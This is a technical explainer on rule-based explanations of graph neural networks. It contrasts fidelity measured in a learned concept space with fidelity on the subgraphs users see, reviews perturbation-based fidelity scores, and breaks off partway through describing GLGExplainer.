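# Rule-based explanations of graph neural networks: fidelity in concept space and fidelity on the subgraphs users see

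## Message-passing networks, concepts and logical rules

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually some data on each node. Chemists use these networks to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The predictions are good but come without explanations. One way to explain them afterwards is with a logical rule, such as "if the molecule contains a nitro group and a ring of six carbons, the network predicts that it is mutagenic" (able to cause genetic mutations). A chemist can check such a rule against a drawing of the molecule. It is harder to check whether the rule is true of the network, because no step in the network searches for nitro groups or rings. The network does arithmetic on nodes and their neighbours, and the rule has to represent that arithmetic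 accurately.

### From a graph to a prediction

Every node starts with a feature vector, a short list of numbers. In a molecule the vector usually marks the element: if only oxygen and nitrogen occur, (1, 0) can stand for oxygen and (0, 1) for nitrogen. Layer by layer, the network replaces these vectors with *embeddings*, vectors that also reflect what surrounds the node. The operation inside each layer is *message passing*. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave it a general form that covered at least eight earlier models, and Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, write one layer as

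$$h_v^{l+1} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(h_v^{l},\ \mathrm{AGG}(\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{l}, h_u^{l}) : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\})\big)$$

Here $h_v^{l}$ is the embedding of node $v$ after $l$ layers, and $h_v^{0}$ is its feature vector. MSG computes a message from each neighbour, AGG merges the messages into one vector (by sum, mean or maximum), and UPD combines that vector with the node's own previous embedding. The order of the neighbours does not affect the output of AGG. Training sets the weights in these functions, and all nodes in a layer share the same weights.

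The graph convolutional network (GCN) is one of the simplest examples. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes its layer as taking the mean of the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$, and setting any negative entry to zero. For example, the layer could be applied to three atoms in a row, O–N–O, the core of a nitro group, using an invented matrix $W$ with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3).

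| Atom | Features | Mean of self and neighbours | Embedding after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left oxygen | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) |
| Right oxygen | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.5, 1.5) |

To classify the whole molecule, the network combines these three vectors into one. This step is called *pooling*, or readout, and usually takes a sum, mean or maximum. Here the mean gives the *graph embedding* (2/3, 4/3). A final set of weights turns the graph embedding into one score per class. If the score for "mutagenic" is three times the first number minus the second, it is 3 × 2/3 − 4/3 = 2/3. If the score for "not mutagenic" is 0, the softmax function, which is the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, gives "mutagenic" a probability of about 66%.

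The two oxygens end up with the same embedding because their surroundings match. Neither embedding contains information about the other oxygen until the second layer, because the nitrogen is between them.

### Neighbourhoods and computation trees

After $L$ layers, a node's embedding can depend only on its *L-hop neighbourhood*, which consists of the nodes within $L$ steps of it and the edges among them. Only some of the information in this neighbourhood reaches the node, through a set of message paths that form its *computation tree*.

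*Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) builds the tree recursively. A tree of depth zero is the node's features. A tree of depth $t$ has the node at its root and, for each neighbour, a branch that is the neighbour's own tree of depth $t-1$. A neighbour's neighbours include the original node, so the same node can appear in the tree more than once. The left oxygen's tree of depth two runs from that oxygen to nitrogen and then to both oxygens, so it has four nodes although the molecule has three.

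The difference between neighbourhood and computation tree becomes serious when a graph contains rings. Within two hops of any atom, the neighbourhood in a triangle of three carbons is the whole triangle, while in a ring of six carbons it is an open chain of five. Yet the computation trees of depth two are identical: a carbon with two carbon branches, each of which has two more, for seven nodes in all. The tree unrolls the triangle into separate paths and does not show that some of its nodes are the same atom.

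Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, state that an $L$-layer network gives the same output at a node whether it runs on the graph or on the node's computation tree of depth $L$, which they call its "unravelling". Two nodes with the same tree therefore get the same embedding, even if their neighbourhoods differ. The meaning of "receptive field" varies between papers. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), in *GraphTrail*, use it for the computation tree, while Geng and colleagues use it for the L-hop neighbourhood.

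### What these networks cannot tell apart

Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. The one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman test, or 1-WL, is an old and fast way to show that two graphs are not. Colour every node by its features. Then, in each round, give every node a new colour that depends on its old colour and on the colours of its neighbours, repeats included:

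$$c^{t}(v) = \mathrm{Hash}\big(c^{t-1}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{t-1}(u) : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\!\}\big)$$

The hash assigns a different colour to every different input. If the two graphs have different numbers of nodes of any colour after any round, they are not isomorphic. If the colours stop splitting and the counts still agree, the test is inconclusive.

The formula closely resembles a message-passing layer, and Xu and colleagues proved that whenever a message-passing network gives two graphs different embeddings, the colour test separates them too. The argument is by induction. If two nodes have the same colour after some round, they had the same colour before it, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. If nodes with equal colours also had equal embeddings up to that point, the next layer receives the same inputs at both nodes and must return the same output.

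A message-passing network can distinguish fewer graphs than 1-WL. To match 1-WL, its aggregation, update and pooling must all map different inputs to different outputs, but averaging can map different inputs to the same output. For example, the GCN layer above gives the same embedding to a nitrogen bonded to one oxygen and a nitrogen bonded to another nitrogen and two oxygens, because half the atoms in each average are nitrogen. 1-WL distinguishes the two nitrogens in its first round.

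Standard message-passing networks cannot always detect rings. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈, and *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives them as a pair of real molecules that no standard message-passing network can distinguish. Such a network must make the same prediction for both, although only decalin contains a six-carbon ring. According to results that Jegelka collects, these networks also cannot determine the number of cycles in a graph, and the only connected patterns of three or more nodes they can count are stars. A nitro group, one nitrogen with two oxygens attached, is a star. The network can therefore detect the first half of the mutagenicity rule, the nitro group, but not the second half, the ring, if the rule is taken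 literally and the node features don't already include ring sizes.

This seems to matter little for accuracy on the usual benchmarks. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, found that the colour test identifies almost every graph in most standard datasets, so the best accuracy it permits is often close to 100%. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) agrees that data often limits accuracy more than expressiveness does, except for molecular properties that depend on counting rings. Zopf's result is less reassuring for explanation, because a network can classify every molecule in a dataset correctly using a pattern that merely correlates with six-carbon rings there. A rule that names the ring would then agree with the network on those molecules but misdescribe what it computes.

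### When a graph contains a pattern

"The molecule contains a nitro group" is a statement about *subgraph isomorphism*. A pattern occurs in a graph if one can match each node of the pattern to a different node of the graph so that the features agree and every edge of the pattern matches an edge of the graph. Armgaan and colleagues use this definition, which allows the graph to have extra edges among the matched nodes. A stricter definition forbids them. For example, an open chain of six carbons occurs in a six-carbon ring under the first definition but not the second, because the ring has an extra bond joining the ends of the chain.

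The check is slow because nodes have no fixed order, so there is no set starting point. A six-atom pattern can be assigned to the atoms of a 30-atom molecule in 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 ways, about 428 million. Good algorithms rule out most of these early, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponential time in bad cases. Geng and colleagues matched explanation subgraphs against test graphs with the standard VF2 algorithm, allowed ten minutes per graph, and left out the few that took longer. Finding good patterns is even harder, because a graph with $n$ nodes can have up to $2^n$ subgraphs, which is over a billion for 30 atoms.

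### Concepts and rules

A *concept* is a symbol in a rule that stands for a pattern in graphs. Write $N$ for "contains a nitro group" and $R$ for "contains a six-carbon ring". A *literal* is a concept or its negation: $N$, or $\neg N$ for "contains no nitro group". A *conjunction* joins literals with "and" ($\wedge$) and is true when all of them are. A *disjunction* joins them with "or" ($\vee$) and needs only one. The example that Geng and colleagues use to show how such rules work is a single conjunction:

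$$N \wedge R \Rightarrow \text{mutagenic}$$

If a molecule has the ring but no nitro group, $R$ is true and $N$ is false, so the condition is false and the rule does not assign the molecule to the mutagenic class.

One conjunction rarely covers a class. Compounds with three or more fused rings also tend to be mutagenic. If $F$ stands for that pattern, the rule could become $(N \wedge R) \vee F$. This form, an "or" of "ands", is called *disjunctive normal form* (DNF). Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" has an equivalent in DNF, and people find it easy to read because each conjunction is one complete way for a graph to qualify. The reverse, an "and" of "ors", is conjunctive normal form. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, prefer this form inside each rule because it lets one requirement take several forms.

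A complete explanation has a *class rule* for every class. Ideally, as Armgaan and colleagues formulate the problem, the only class rule true of any given graph is the one for the class that the network predicts.

### What a rule adds to a highlighted subgraph

All this assumes that a trained network already exists. An explainer that leaves that network unchanged is *post hoc*. The alternative is to design a self-explaining network, with the reasons built into its architecture, but this doesn't help someone who already has an ordinary network.

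Most post hoc explainers for GNNs are *local*, meaning they take one graph and mark the part of it that most influenced the prediction. Lu and colleagues write that local explanations "explain predictions, not the predictor". If a local explainer highlights the nitro group in a molecule that the network classes as mutagenic, a chemist learns which atoms mattered in that molecule, but not whether the nitro group would have been enough without the ring, or whether it has the same effect in other molecules. A highlight also can't show that the prediction depended on something being absent.

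A *global* explainer describes the network's behaviour over a whole dataset. XGNN, an early example, does this without logic by generating a typical graph for each class. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) object in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* that such a prototype misses how patterns combine. A rule states the combination explicitly, including any negations. It also gives a prediction for graphs that nobody has looked at yet, so we can measure how often the rule and the network agree (the rule's *fidelity*).

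A rule is further removed from the data than a highlighted subgraph, which is part of the molecule on the screen. A symbol such as $N$ has no meaning until it is linked to atoms and bonds. Here a chemist's definition provides the link, but a rule explainer has to find its own concepts, and these may be clusters of vectors with no obvious picture.

### The recurring datasets

Five datasets come up again and again in experiments on rule explainers. The sizes below are those that Geng and colleagues report.

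| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Features per node | Task | Known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30.3 | 14 | Is the molecule mutagenic to a bacterium? | Partial chemical knowledge |
| BBBP | 2,050 | 23.9 | 9 | Does the molecule cross the blood–brain barrier? | None given |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 29.9 | 37 | Is the molecule active against cancer? | None given |
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | Does the graph contain exactly two of three planted shapes? | Yes |
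| IMDB | 1,000 | 19.8 | 0 | To which of two classes does a network of film actors belong? | None given |

Toxicologists have long linked nitro groups and fused rings to mutagenicity, but no short rule covers the Mutagenicity dataset. Armgaan and colleagues cite a list of eight toxic substructures that together identify 75% of the mutagens. The class labels can be confusing because mutagens are class 0 in Mutagenicity but class 1 in MUTAG, a much smaller related dataset of 188 molecules.

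BAMultiShapes is synthetic, and its makers know the answer because they put it there. Azzolin and colleagues generated random graphs of the Barabási–Albert type, in which a few nodes collect many of the edges, and attached small shapes at random positions: a house ($H$), a wheel ($W$) and a grid ($G$). Graphs with none, one or all three of the shapes belong to class 0, and graphs with exactly two belong to class 1. Geng and colleagues give the rule for class 1 as $(H \wedge W) \vee (H \wedge G) \vee (W \wedge G)$. That is slightly too generous, because it is also true of graphs with all three shapes. The exact version needs negations:

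$$(H \wedge W \wedge \neg G) \vee (H \wedge G \wedge \neg W) \vee (W \wedge G \wedge \neg H)$$

The two versions hardly differ in practice, since graphs with all three shapes are rare and the test set of Azzolin and colleagues had none. In either version, the formula describes how the labels were assigned. A network trained on those labels may have learned something else, and an explainer that returned the formula would then misdescribe the network.

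## Two places to test a rule: the concept space and the subgraph

To compare its rule with a network's predictions, an explainer must first determine which concepts each graph has. Suppose the rule is $N \Rightarrow \text{mutagenic}$. Inside the explainer, $N$ may be a cluster of vectors, and a molecule has the concept if some part of it maps into the cluster. The user sees only a drawing of one subgraph, perhaps a nitro group with two carbons attached, and looks for it in the molecule. A molecule can match the cluster but not the drawing, or the reverse, so one rule can have two different fidelities.

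### Two definitions and a bound

Let $f(G)$ be the class that the network predicts for graph $G$, and let the rule use $k$ concepts. The vector $c(G)$ has $k$ entries. Entry $c_i(G)$ is 1 if the explainer's internal test finds concept $i$ in $G$, and 0 if not. The *concept space* is the internal representation in which that test takes place. The vector $s(G)$ also has $k$ entries, but $s_i(G)$ is 1 only if the *representative subgraph* of concept $i$, the one that the user sees, occurs in $G$. The rule $R$ turns either vector into a class. *Concept-space fidelity* and *subgraph fidelity* are then

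$$F_c = P\big(R(c(G)) = f(G)\big), \qquad F_s = P\big(R(s(G)) = f(G)\big)$$

In practice $P$ is the share of graphs in a test set, so both values depend on the dataset as well as on the rule and the network. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, found the same dependence in their own measures of faithfulness. If each class has its own rule, $R$ may return no class or several. Geng and colleagues count both outcomes as errors in data-grounded fidelity, their version of $F_s$.

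The two fidelities use the same $R$ and the same $f$, which limits how far apart they can be. On any graph where $c(G) = s(G)$, the rule returns the same class in both tests, so it is right in both or wrong in both. Only the other graphs can contribute to the difference, and each of them changes the count of agreements by at most one. Hence

$$|F_c - F_s| \le P\big(c(G) \ne s(G)\big) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(c_i(G) \ne s_i(G)\big)$$

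The second inequality holds because the vectors differ only if at least one entry does. Small errors can therefore add up in a long rule. If a rule uses ten concepts and the drawing of each fails on 4% of graphs, the bound allows a gap of up to 40 points. The real gap is often smaller. In the rule $N \vee F$, a mistake about $N$ makes no difference if the molecule has $F$, and some mistakes turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

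Training on concept-space fidelity does nothing to reduce the right-hand side. The rule learner receives pairs of $c(G)$ and $f(G)$ and searches for the $R$ that makes them agree most often. The vector $s(G)$ does not appear in this objective, so replacing every representative subgraph with a random one would change neither the objective's value nor the learned rule. Geng and colleagues report that GraphTrail's developers argued that badly drawn subgraphs do not affect its fidelity, because it computes fidelity on computation trees. They are right, but this also means that users can't judge the quality of the drawings from that fidelity score.

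### One hundred graphs

Suppose a network puts 60 of 100 graphs in class 1 and 40 in class 0. An explainer finds one concept and the rule "class 1 if the concept is present, otherwise class 0". The table compares the internal test with three possible drawings of the concept.

| What decides that the concept is present | Present in the 60 class-1 graphs | Present in the 40 class-0 graphs | Agreements with the network | Fidelity |
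|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 57 | 3 | 57 + 37 | 94% |
| A real subgraph, but a poor example | 20 | 2 | 20 + 38 | 58% |
| An impossible subgraph | 0 | 0 | 0 + 40 | 40% |
| A subgraph that every graph contains | 60 | 40 | 60 + 0 | 60% |

The rule has 94% fidelity in the concept space whichever drawing the user receives. If every graph with the real subgraph also has the concept, the internal test and the drawing give different results on 37 graphs in class 1 and one in class 0, so the bound on the drop in fidelity is 38 points. The actual drop is 36 points, because the rule loses 37 agreements with the GNN and gains one. For the impossible subgraph, the bound is 60 points and the actual drop is 54.

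In the bottom two rows, an impossible subgraph makes the rule always predict class 0, and a subgraph that every graph contains makes it always predict class 1. Their scores of 40% and 60% are just the sizes of the classes. If the network had put 90 graphs in class 0, the impossible subgraph would have scored 90%. The useless subgraph in every graph also scores higher than the real but poor example, which identifies class 1 correctly in 20 of the 22 graphs where it occurs and scores lower only because it misses the other 40. Subgraph fidelity is hard to interpret without the class sizes, and it doesn't distinguish a wrong drawing from one that is correct but incomplete.

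### How grounding fails

*Grounding* ties a concept to something observable in the input graph. It can fail before any subgraph is drawn if the explainer has formed a *mixed concept*, such as a cluster that contains both nitro groups and fused rings. A rule that links this cluster to mutagenicity may agree well with the network, because both patterns indicate the same class, but no single subgraph can represent both. A drawing of the nitro group would not describe any molecule that has only the fused rings. Geng and colleagues consider this the critical weakness of GLGExplainer, which forms its concepts by clustering local explanations.

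A coherent concept can still have an *unrepresentative example*. Every member of a cluster might contain a nitro group, but the one the explainer displays might also include a nearby chlorine atom. An exact match then requires the chlorine, so most molecules with the concept fail the test. This is a serious problem outside chemistry. *GnnXemplar* (2025) found that explainers designed for whole graphs did badly on the classification of single nodes, and concluded that subgraphs rarely repeat exactly in real-world graphs. In some cases an explainer returned a subgraph that did not apply to any node.

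With a *many-to-one map*, different subgraphs produce the same internal object. A triangle of carbons and a ring of six carbons have the same computation tree of depth two, so a concept that consists of this tree is present in both. If the concept were drawn as the triangle, most molecules that have the concept would not contain the subgraph shown. Better clustering can't separate the triangle from the ring, because the network computes the same embedding for both, though it could separate the parts of a mixed concept. An accurate display would have to show the tree or list all the subgraphs that produce it.

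An *impossible subgraph* does not occur in any graph. One example is a ring containing a hydrogen atom, since hydrogen forms only one bond. Geng and colleagues obtained such drawings from GraphTrail. A concept drawn this way counts as absent from every molecule, so a negated condition such as "does not contain this ring" excludes nothing.

Finally, *containment can be too permissive*. Matching ignores the nodes around the matched ones, which message passing takes into account. For example, O–N–O matches part of a nitrate ester, where the nitrogen is bonded to three oxygens. In the GCN layer of the earlier example, the average at that nitrogen is (3/4, 1/4) instead of (2/3, 1/3), so its embedding differs and the concept may be absent even though the drawing matches. Small drawings are most prone to this problem, but large ones are more likely to include incidental atoms, so changing the size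 often swaps one error for the other. Permissive matching can also make two class rules true at once if one class's drawing is part of the other's.

### Fidelity by deleting and keeping

Papers on local explainers use the word "fidelity" for a different measurement, in which the evaluator changes the graph and observes the network's output. Let $E_i$ be the subgraph that an explainer highlights in graph $G_i$, and let $p(y_i \mid G)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $y_i$. In the notation of Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, the standard scores over $n$ graphs are

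$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[p(y_i \mid G_i) - p(y_i \mid G_i \setminus E_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[p(y_i \mid G_i) - p(y_i \mid E_i)\big]$$

and $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$. For $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ the evaluator deletes the explanation, and a large drop suggests that it was necessary. For $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ the evaluator keeps only the explanation, and a small drop suggests that it was sufficient. Suppose a network gives a molecule a 90% probability of being mutagenic, 30% after the nitro group is gone, and 80% for the nitro group alone. Then $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0.6, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is 0.1 and $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ is 0.5. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also gives a combined "characterization score", the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-$, which is 0.72 here.

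The labels are not standard. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the plus sign in its formulas for keeping the subgraph and the minus sign for removing it, so readers have to check each paper's definition before comparing numbers.

Some explainers use the same idea to find explanations. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches through connected subgraphs and scores each one by its Shapley value. The Shapley value is an average of how much the network's output changes when the subgraph joins different sets of the surrounding nodes.

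A rule can have perfect rule fidelity even when the perturbation fidelity of its pattern is close to zero. Suppose that, in a dataset, a six-carbon ring occurs in every molecule with a nitro group and in no others, and that the network responds only to the nitro group. The rule "ring, therefore mutagenic" agrees with the network on every molecule. But deleting the ring while leaving the nitro group in place would barely change the output, so $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ for the ring would be close to zero. The perturbation test is better here for finding which pattern the network uses, because it separates two patterns that always occur together in the data.

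Testing a rule on the subgraph also has a serious weakness, because a network learns from whole molecules and its output on a fragment may mean very little. Zheng and colleagues point out that the explanation in MUTAG, a nitro group, has only two edges, far fewer than any molecule in training. Such a fragment is *out of distribution*. If the probability drops, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the unfamiliar input, and the score doesn't separate the two.

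They propose changing the graph less. The robust version of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and the robust version of $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ keeps each edge outside the explanation with probability $\alpha_2$. Both average over many random samples. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original scores, while $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves every graph intact and makes both scores zero. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. At that setting, 81% of the $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ samples for a two-edge explanation delete neither edge, so the scores are useful for ranking explanations, but their size means little.

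To test the rankings, Zheng and colleagues took the known motif in each of four datasets and damaged it by controlled amounts, removing some true edges and adding false ones. A good version of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ should fall steadily as the damage grows, giving a rank correlation of −1 between the two. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the correlations for the original $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ ranged from −1.00 to +1.00, with −0.19 on MUTAG with a GCN. The robust version reached −0.99 or better in seven of the eight and had the wrong sign in the eighth. This is a large improvement, but the test treats the motif as the correct explanation, which assumes the network learned to use it. Neither version accounts for an explanation's size, and both give the best possible result to an explanation that consists of the whole graph.

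GInX-Eval instead retrains the network on perturbed graphs so that they fall within its training distribution. However, the evaluator then measures a different network from the one being explained.

### How much depends on the perturbation

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed that the common faithfulness scores are versions of one formula. Each is the average of $d(p(\cdot \mid G),\, p(\cdot \mid G'))$, where $G'$ is a randomly altered copy of $G$ and $d$ measures the distance between the two outputs. The evaluator alters only what lies outside the explanation to estimate sufficiency, and alters the explanation itself to estimate necessity. The scores differ in $d$ and in the alterations allowed.

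The paper proves that, for some networks and graphs, changing the distribution of alterations can move a score by the entire range of $d$. In an experiment with three networks, changing the alterations also changed which network ranked first, although the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs.

A second result is that $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ can fail to penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. If a one-layer network classifies the node at the end of a long line of nodes, only that node's immediate neighbour can influence the prediction. An explanation containing just the edge between those two nodes gets the same $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ as one containing the whole line, because deleting either cuts the end node off from its neighbour. The robust version has the same problem. In one experiment it gave a score of 18 to explanations with the top 30% of edges and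 21 to those with the top 90%. A version that always deletes a fixed number of edges gave 54 and 34 respectively, and the score should fall in this way if the extra edges are irrelevant.

One of the paper's theorems concerns *injective* networks, which map different inputs to different outputs at every step and distinguish graphs as well as 1-WL does. An explanation is strictly faithful if no deletion outside it changes the output and every deletion inside it does. When an injective network classifies a whole graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. This is true whatever weights the network has learned, so the explanation contains no information about them. A shorter explanation can only be approximately faithful. The theorem doesn't apply to rule fidelity, which compares predicted classes, because a small shift in probability usually leaves the class unchanged.

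Even "deleting an edge" is ambiguous. An evaluator can take the edge out of the graph, or leave it in place and set the message along it to zero. Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours and the evaluator removes two of the edges. The remaining message has a weight of 1 if the edges are taken out, but 1/3 if their messages are set to zero. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) ranked edges with each kind of removal, then scored both rankings with each kind. They tested 11 combinations of dataset and network, all using GCNs or networks with attention, in which the weight of each message is learned. In 10 of the 11, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on which removal the evaluator used. In nine, each ranking did better under the kind of removal that had produced it. The two removals give identical results in networks that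 add up unweighted messages.

Subgraph fidelity has none of these difficulties, since it leaves every graph as it is. It pays for this by measuring only agreement.

### Explanations that encode the answer

An explanation can have high agreement even if it has nothing to do with how the network makes its predictions. The clearest demonstration comes from self-explaining networks, in which one part selects a subgraph as the explanation and a second part predicts the class from that subgraph alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, proved for five such architectures that this design does not guarantee that the explanation is the reason for the prediction.

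Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, with class 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the class. The first part of the network can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The second part converts violet to class 1 and green to class 0. Accuracy is perfect and the training loss is minimal, but the user sees a violet or green node as the explanation for a decision that depends on the red and blue nodes.

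To test existing measures, the researchers trained networks to give uninformative explanations of this kind and counted how many each measure rejected. On MUTAG, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ rejected about 5%. A measure that replaces the explanation's surroundings with those from another graph rejected 99% on MUTAG but at most 3% on the coloured graphs. The researchers' own test, EST, tries many graphs between the explanation and the full input, and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction. It rejected at least 94% on MUTAG and about half on the coloured graphs.

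The problem also appeared after ordinary training. One network reached 99% accuracy on the coloured graphs, and EST rejected 87% of its explanations. EST almost never rejected the explanations from another network, which was trained on graphs made from images of digits. EST is deliberately strict, so it may reject a good explanation because an altered graph was out of distribution. It also does not detect irrelevant parts of an explanation that contains the real reasons.

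The same trick also works for post hoc rules. If an explainer has one concept that is present exactly when the network predicts class 1, the rule "concept, therefore class 1" has a concept-space fidelity of 100% for any network. A flexible enough concept learner trained only for agreement with the network can come close to this. Subgraph fidelity can reveal the problem. If the subgraph shown to users is a single carbon atom, which practically every organic molecule contains, subgraph fidelity would be about 60% in the example with 100 graphs.

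### Agreement and mechanism

High subgraph fidelity doesn't show that a rule describes how the network works either, because two procedures can agree on every test graph and still work differently. A rule that names a six-carbon ring misdescribes a standard message-passing network even at 100% subgraph fidelity, because such a network can't always detect the ring. Geng and colleagues link this problem to two older warnings that post hoc explanations may reflect artefacts of learning instead of evidence in the data: Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) and *The Dangers of Post-Hoc Interpretability* (2019) by Laugel and colleagues.

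Part of the difficulty is that a test set can be too small to include every combination of concepts. Ten concepts can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, but a test set with a fifth of the Mutagenicity dataset has only about 870 molecules, and many of them share the same common combinations. Rules that differ only on the missing combinations have the same fidelity on that test set. For example, the two versions of the BAMultiShapes rule have the same fidelity on a test set in which no graph has all three shapes.

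Combining many local explanations into a global one doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) warns that subgraphs sufficient to reproduce a prediction can be counter-intuitive, and that for some classifiers, a model-level explanation built from such subgraphs may also be uninformative.

A better test is to make graphs on which the competing explanations disagree. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) did this for a network that was supposed to recognise a motif. The graphs its explainer generated for the motif's class did not match the motif, which suggested that the network relied on patterns that were only partly right. The researchers then built graphs that contained eight such misleading patterns but not the motif, and the network put a large portion of them in that class. A rule that named the motif could have had high fidelity on the original data but would have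 failed on these graphs.

Researchers can also use a deletion test on class-level explanations. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the patterns listed as important in a class's explanation and checked whether predictions changed. They concluded that two earlier methods that learn typical patterns for each class, ProtGNN and PGIB, did not produce faithful class explanations.

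For a rule, the natural version is to edit a graph $G$ into $G'$ so that the rule's prediction changes, then check whether the network's prediction changes too. The score is still $P(R(s(G')) = f(G'))$, but over edited graphs rather than the originals. This brings back the out-of-distribution problem, though less severely if the edits produce realistic molecules, for example by replacing a nitro group with a group that chemists commonly substitute for it.

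A user who wants to predict the network's output on more molecules of the same kind needs only a rule that agrees with the network, as long as they agree on the subgraphs shown. A user who wants to redesign a molecule so that the network no longer classes it as mutagenic needs to know how the output changes when a pattern is removed, and neither fidelity measures that. Neither user can expect a perfect match. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, argues that any interpretation will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, so a simple verdict of faithful or unfaithful is unproductive.

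## Concepts made by clustering local explanations: GLGExplainer

To build its rules, GLGExplainer clusters the subgraphs that a local explainer highlights across a dataset and learns a formula in which each cluster is a concept. Azzolin and colleagues presented it in 2023 as the first global explainer to produce Boolean combinations of learned concepts, and reported a test fidelity of 96% on BAMultiShapes. Two other teams later measured 48% and 57.5%. One of these teams also tested the rules on the subgraphs that users see, and fidelity on BAMultiShapes fell to zero.

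### From a graph to a concept vector

GLGExplainer starts with PGExplainer, a local explainer that Luo and colleagues published in 2020. PGExplainer trains a small neural network to weight each edge of a graph by its estimated importance to the GNN's prediction. GLGExplainer discards the edges whose weights fall below a threshold, and the remaining edges often form several disconnected pieces. Each piece counts as one local explanation, so a single molecule might yield a nitro group and a separate fragment of a ring.

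The threshold strongly affects what the pieces look like. For BAMultiShapes, Azzolin and colleagues sorted each graph's edge weights from high to low and put the cutoff at the first weight at least 40% below the one before it. With weights of 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.35, for example, the cutoff comes after the third edge. For Mutagenicity, they chose the threshold that best matched the pieces to the known toxic motifs, so the method used some knowledge of the right answer before it formed any concepts.

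A second GNN, $h$, then turns each piece into an embedding of ten numbers. GLGExplainer trains $h$, so its concept space differs from the embedding space of the network it explains. That network influences the rule only through the edges PGExplainer selects and the predictions the rule has to match.

The clusters form around $m$ *prototypes*, which are points $p_1, \dots, p_m$ in the same ten-dimensional space. They start at random positions and move during training. A piece with embedding $e$ belongs to prototype $i$ to the degree

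$$d(p_i, e) = \frac{r_i}{r_1 + \dots + r_m}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\|e-p_i\|^2+1}{\|e-p_i\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The paper calls $d$ a distance function, but it is largest for the nearest prototype. It also writes $d$ as a softmax of the logarithms of the $r_i$, which gives the same value. Suppose there are two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.1 and 4 from the piece. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $r_1$ is 1.1/0.1 = 11 and $r_2$ is 5/4 = 1.25, so the piece belongs to the first prototype with a weight of 11/12.25, or about 90%.

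GLGExplainer then rounds the largest weight to 1 and the others to 0 (the argmax), so that each piece has exactly one concept. This makes the formula unambiguous but hides poor matches. For example, a piece at squared distances of 50 and 60 from the two prototypes resembles neither, and its weights are 50.1% and 49.9%. After rounding, it still counts as a full example of the first concept.

Finally, a graph has a concept if at least one of its pieces does, which gives the concept vector $c(G)$. Computing this vector for a new molecule requires the original GNN, PGExplainer, $h$ and the prototypes, so a chemist can't do it by hand.

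### Learning the formula

The last component is an entropy-based *logic explained network* (E-LEN), a small neural network that learns to predict the GNN's output class from the concept vector. E-LENs are usually trained with a penalty that limits how many concepts they use, but Azzolin and colleagues removed this penalty because the rounding step already keeps the concept vectors simple.

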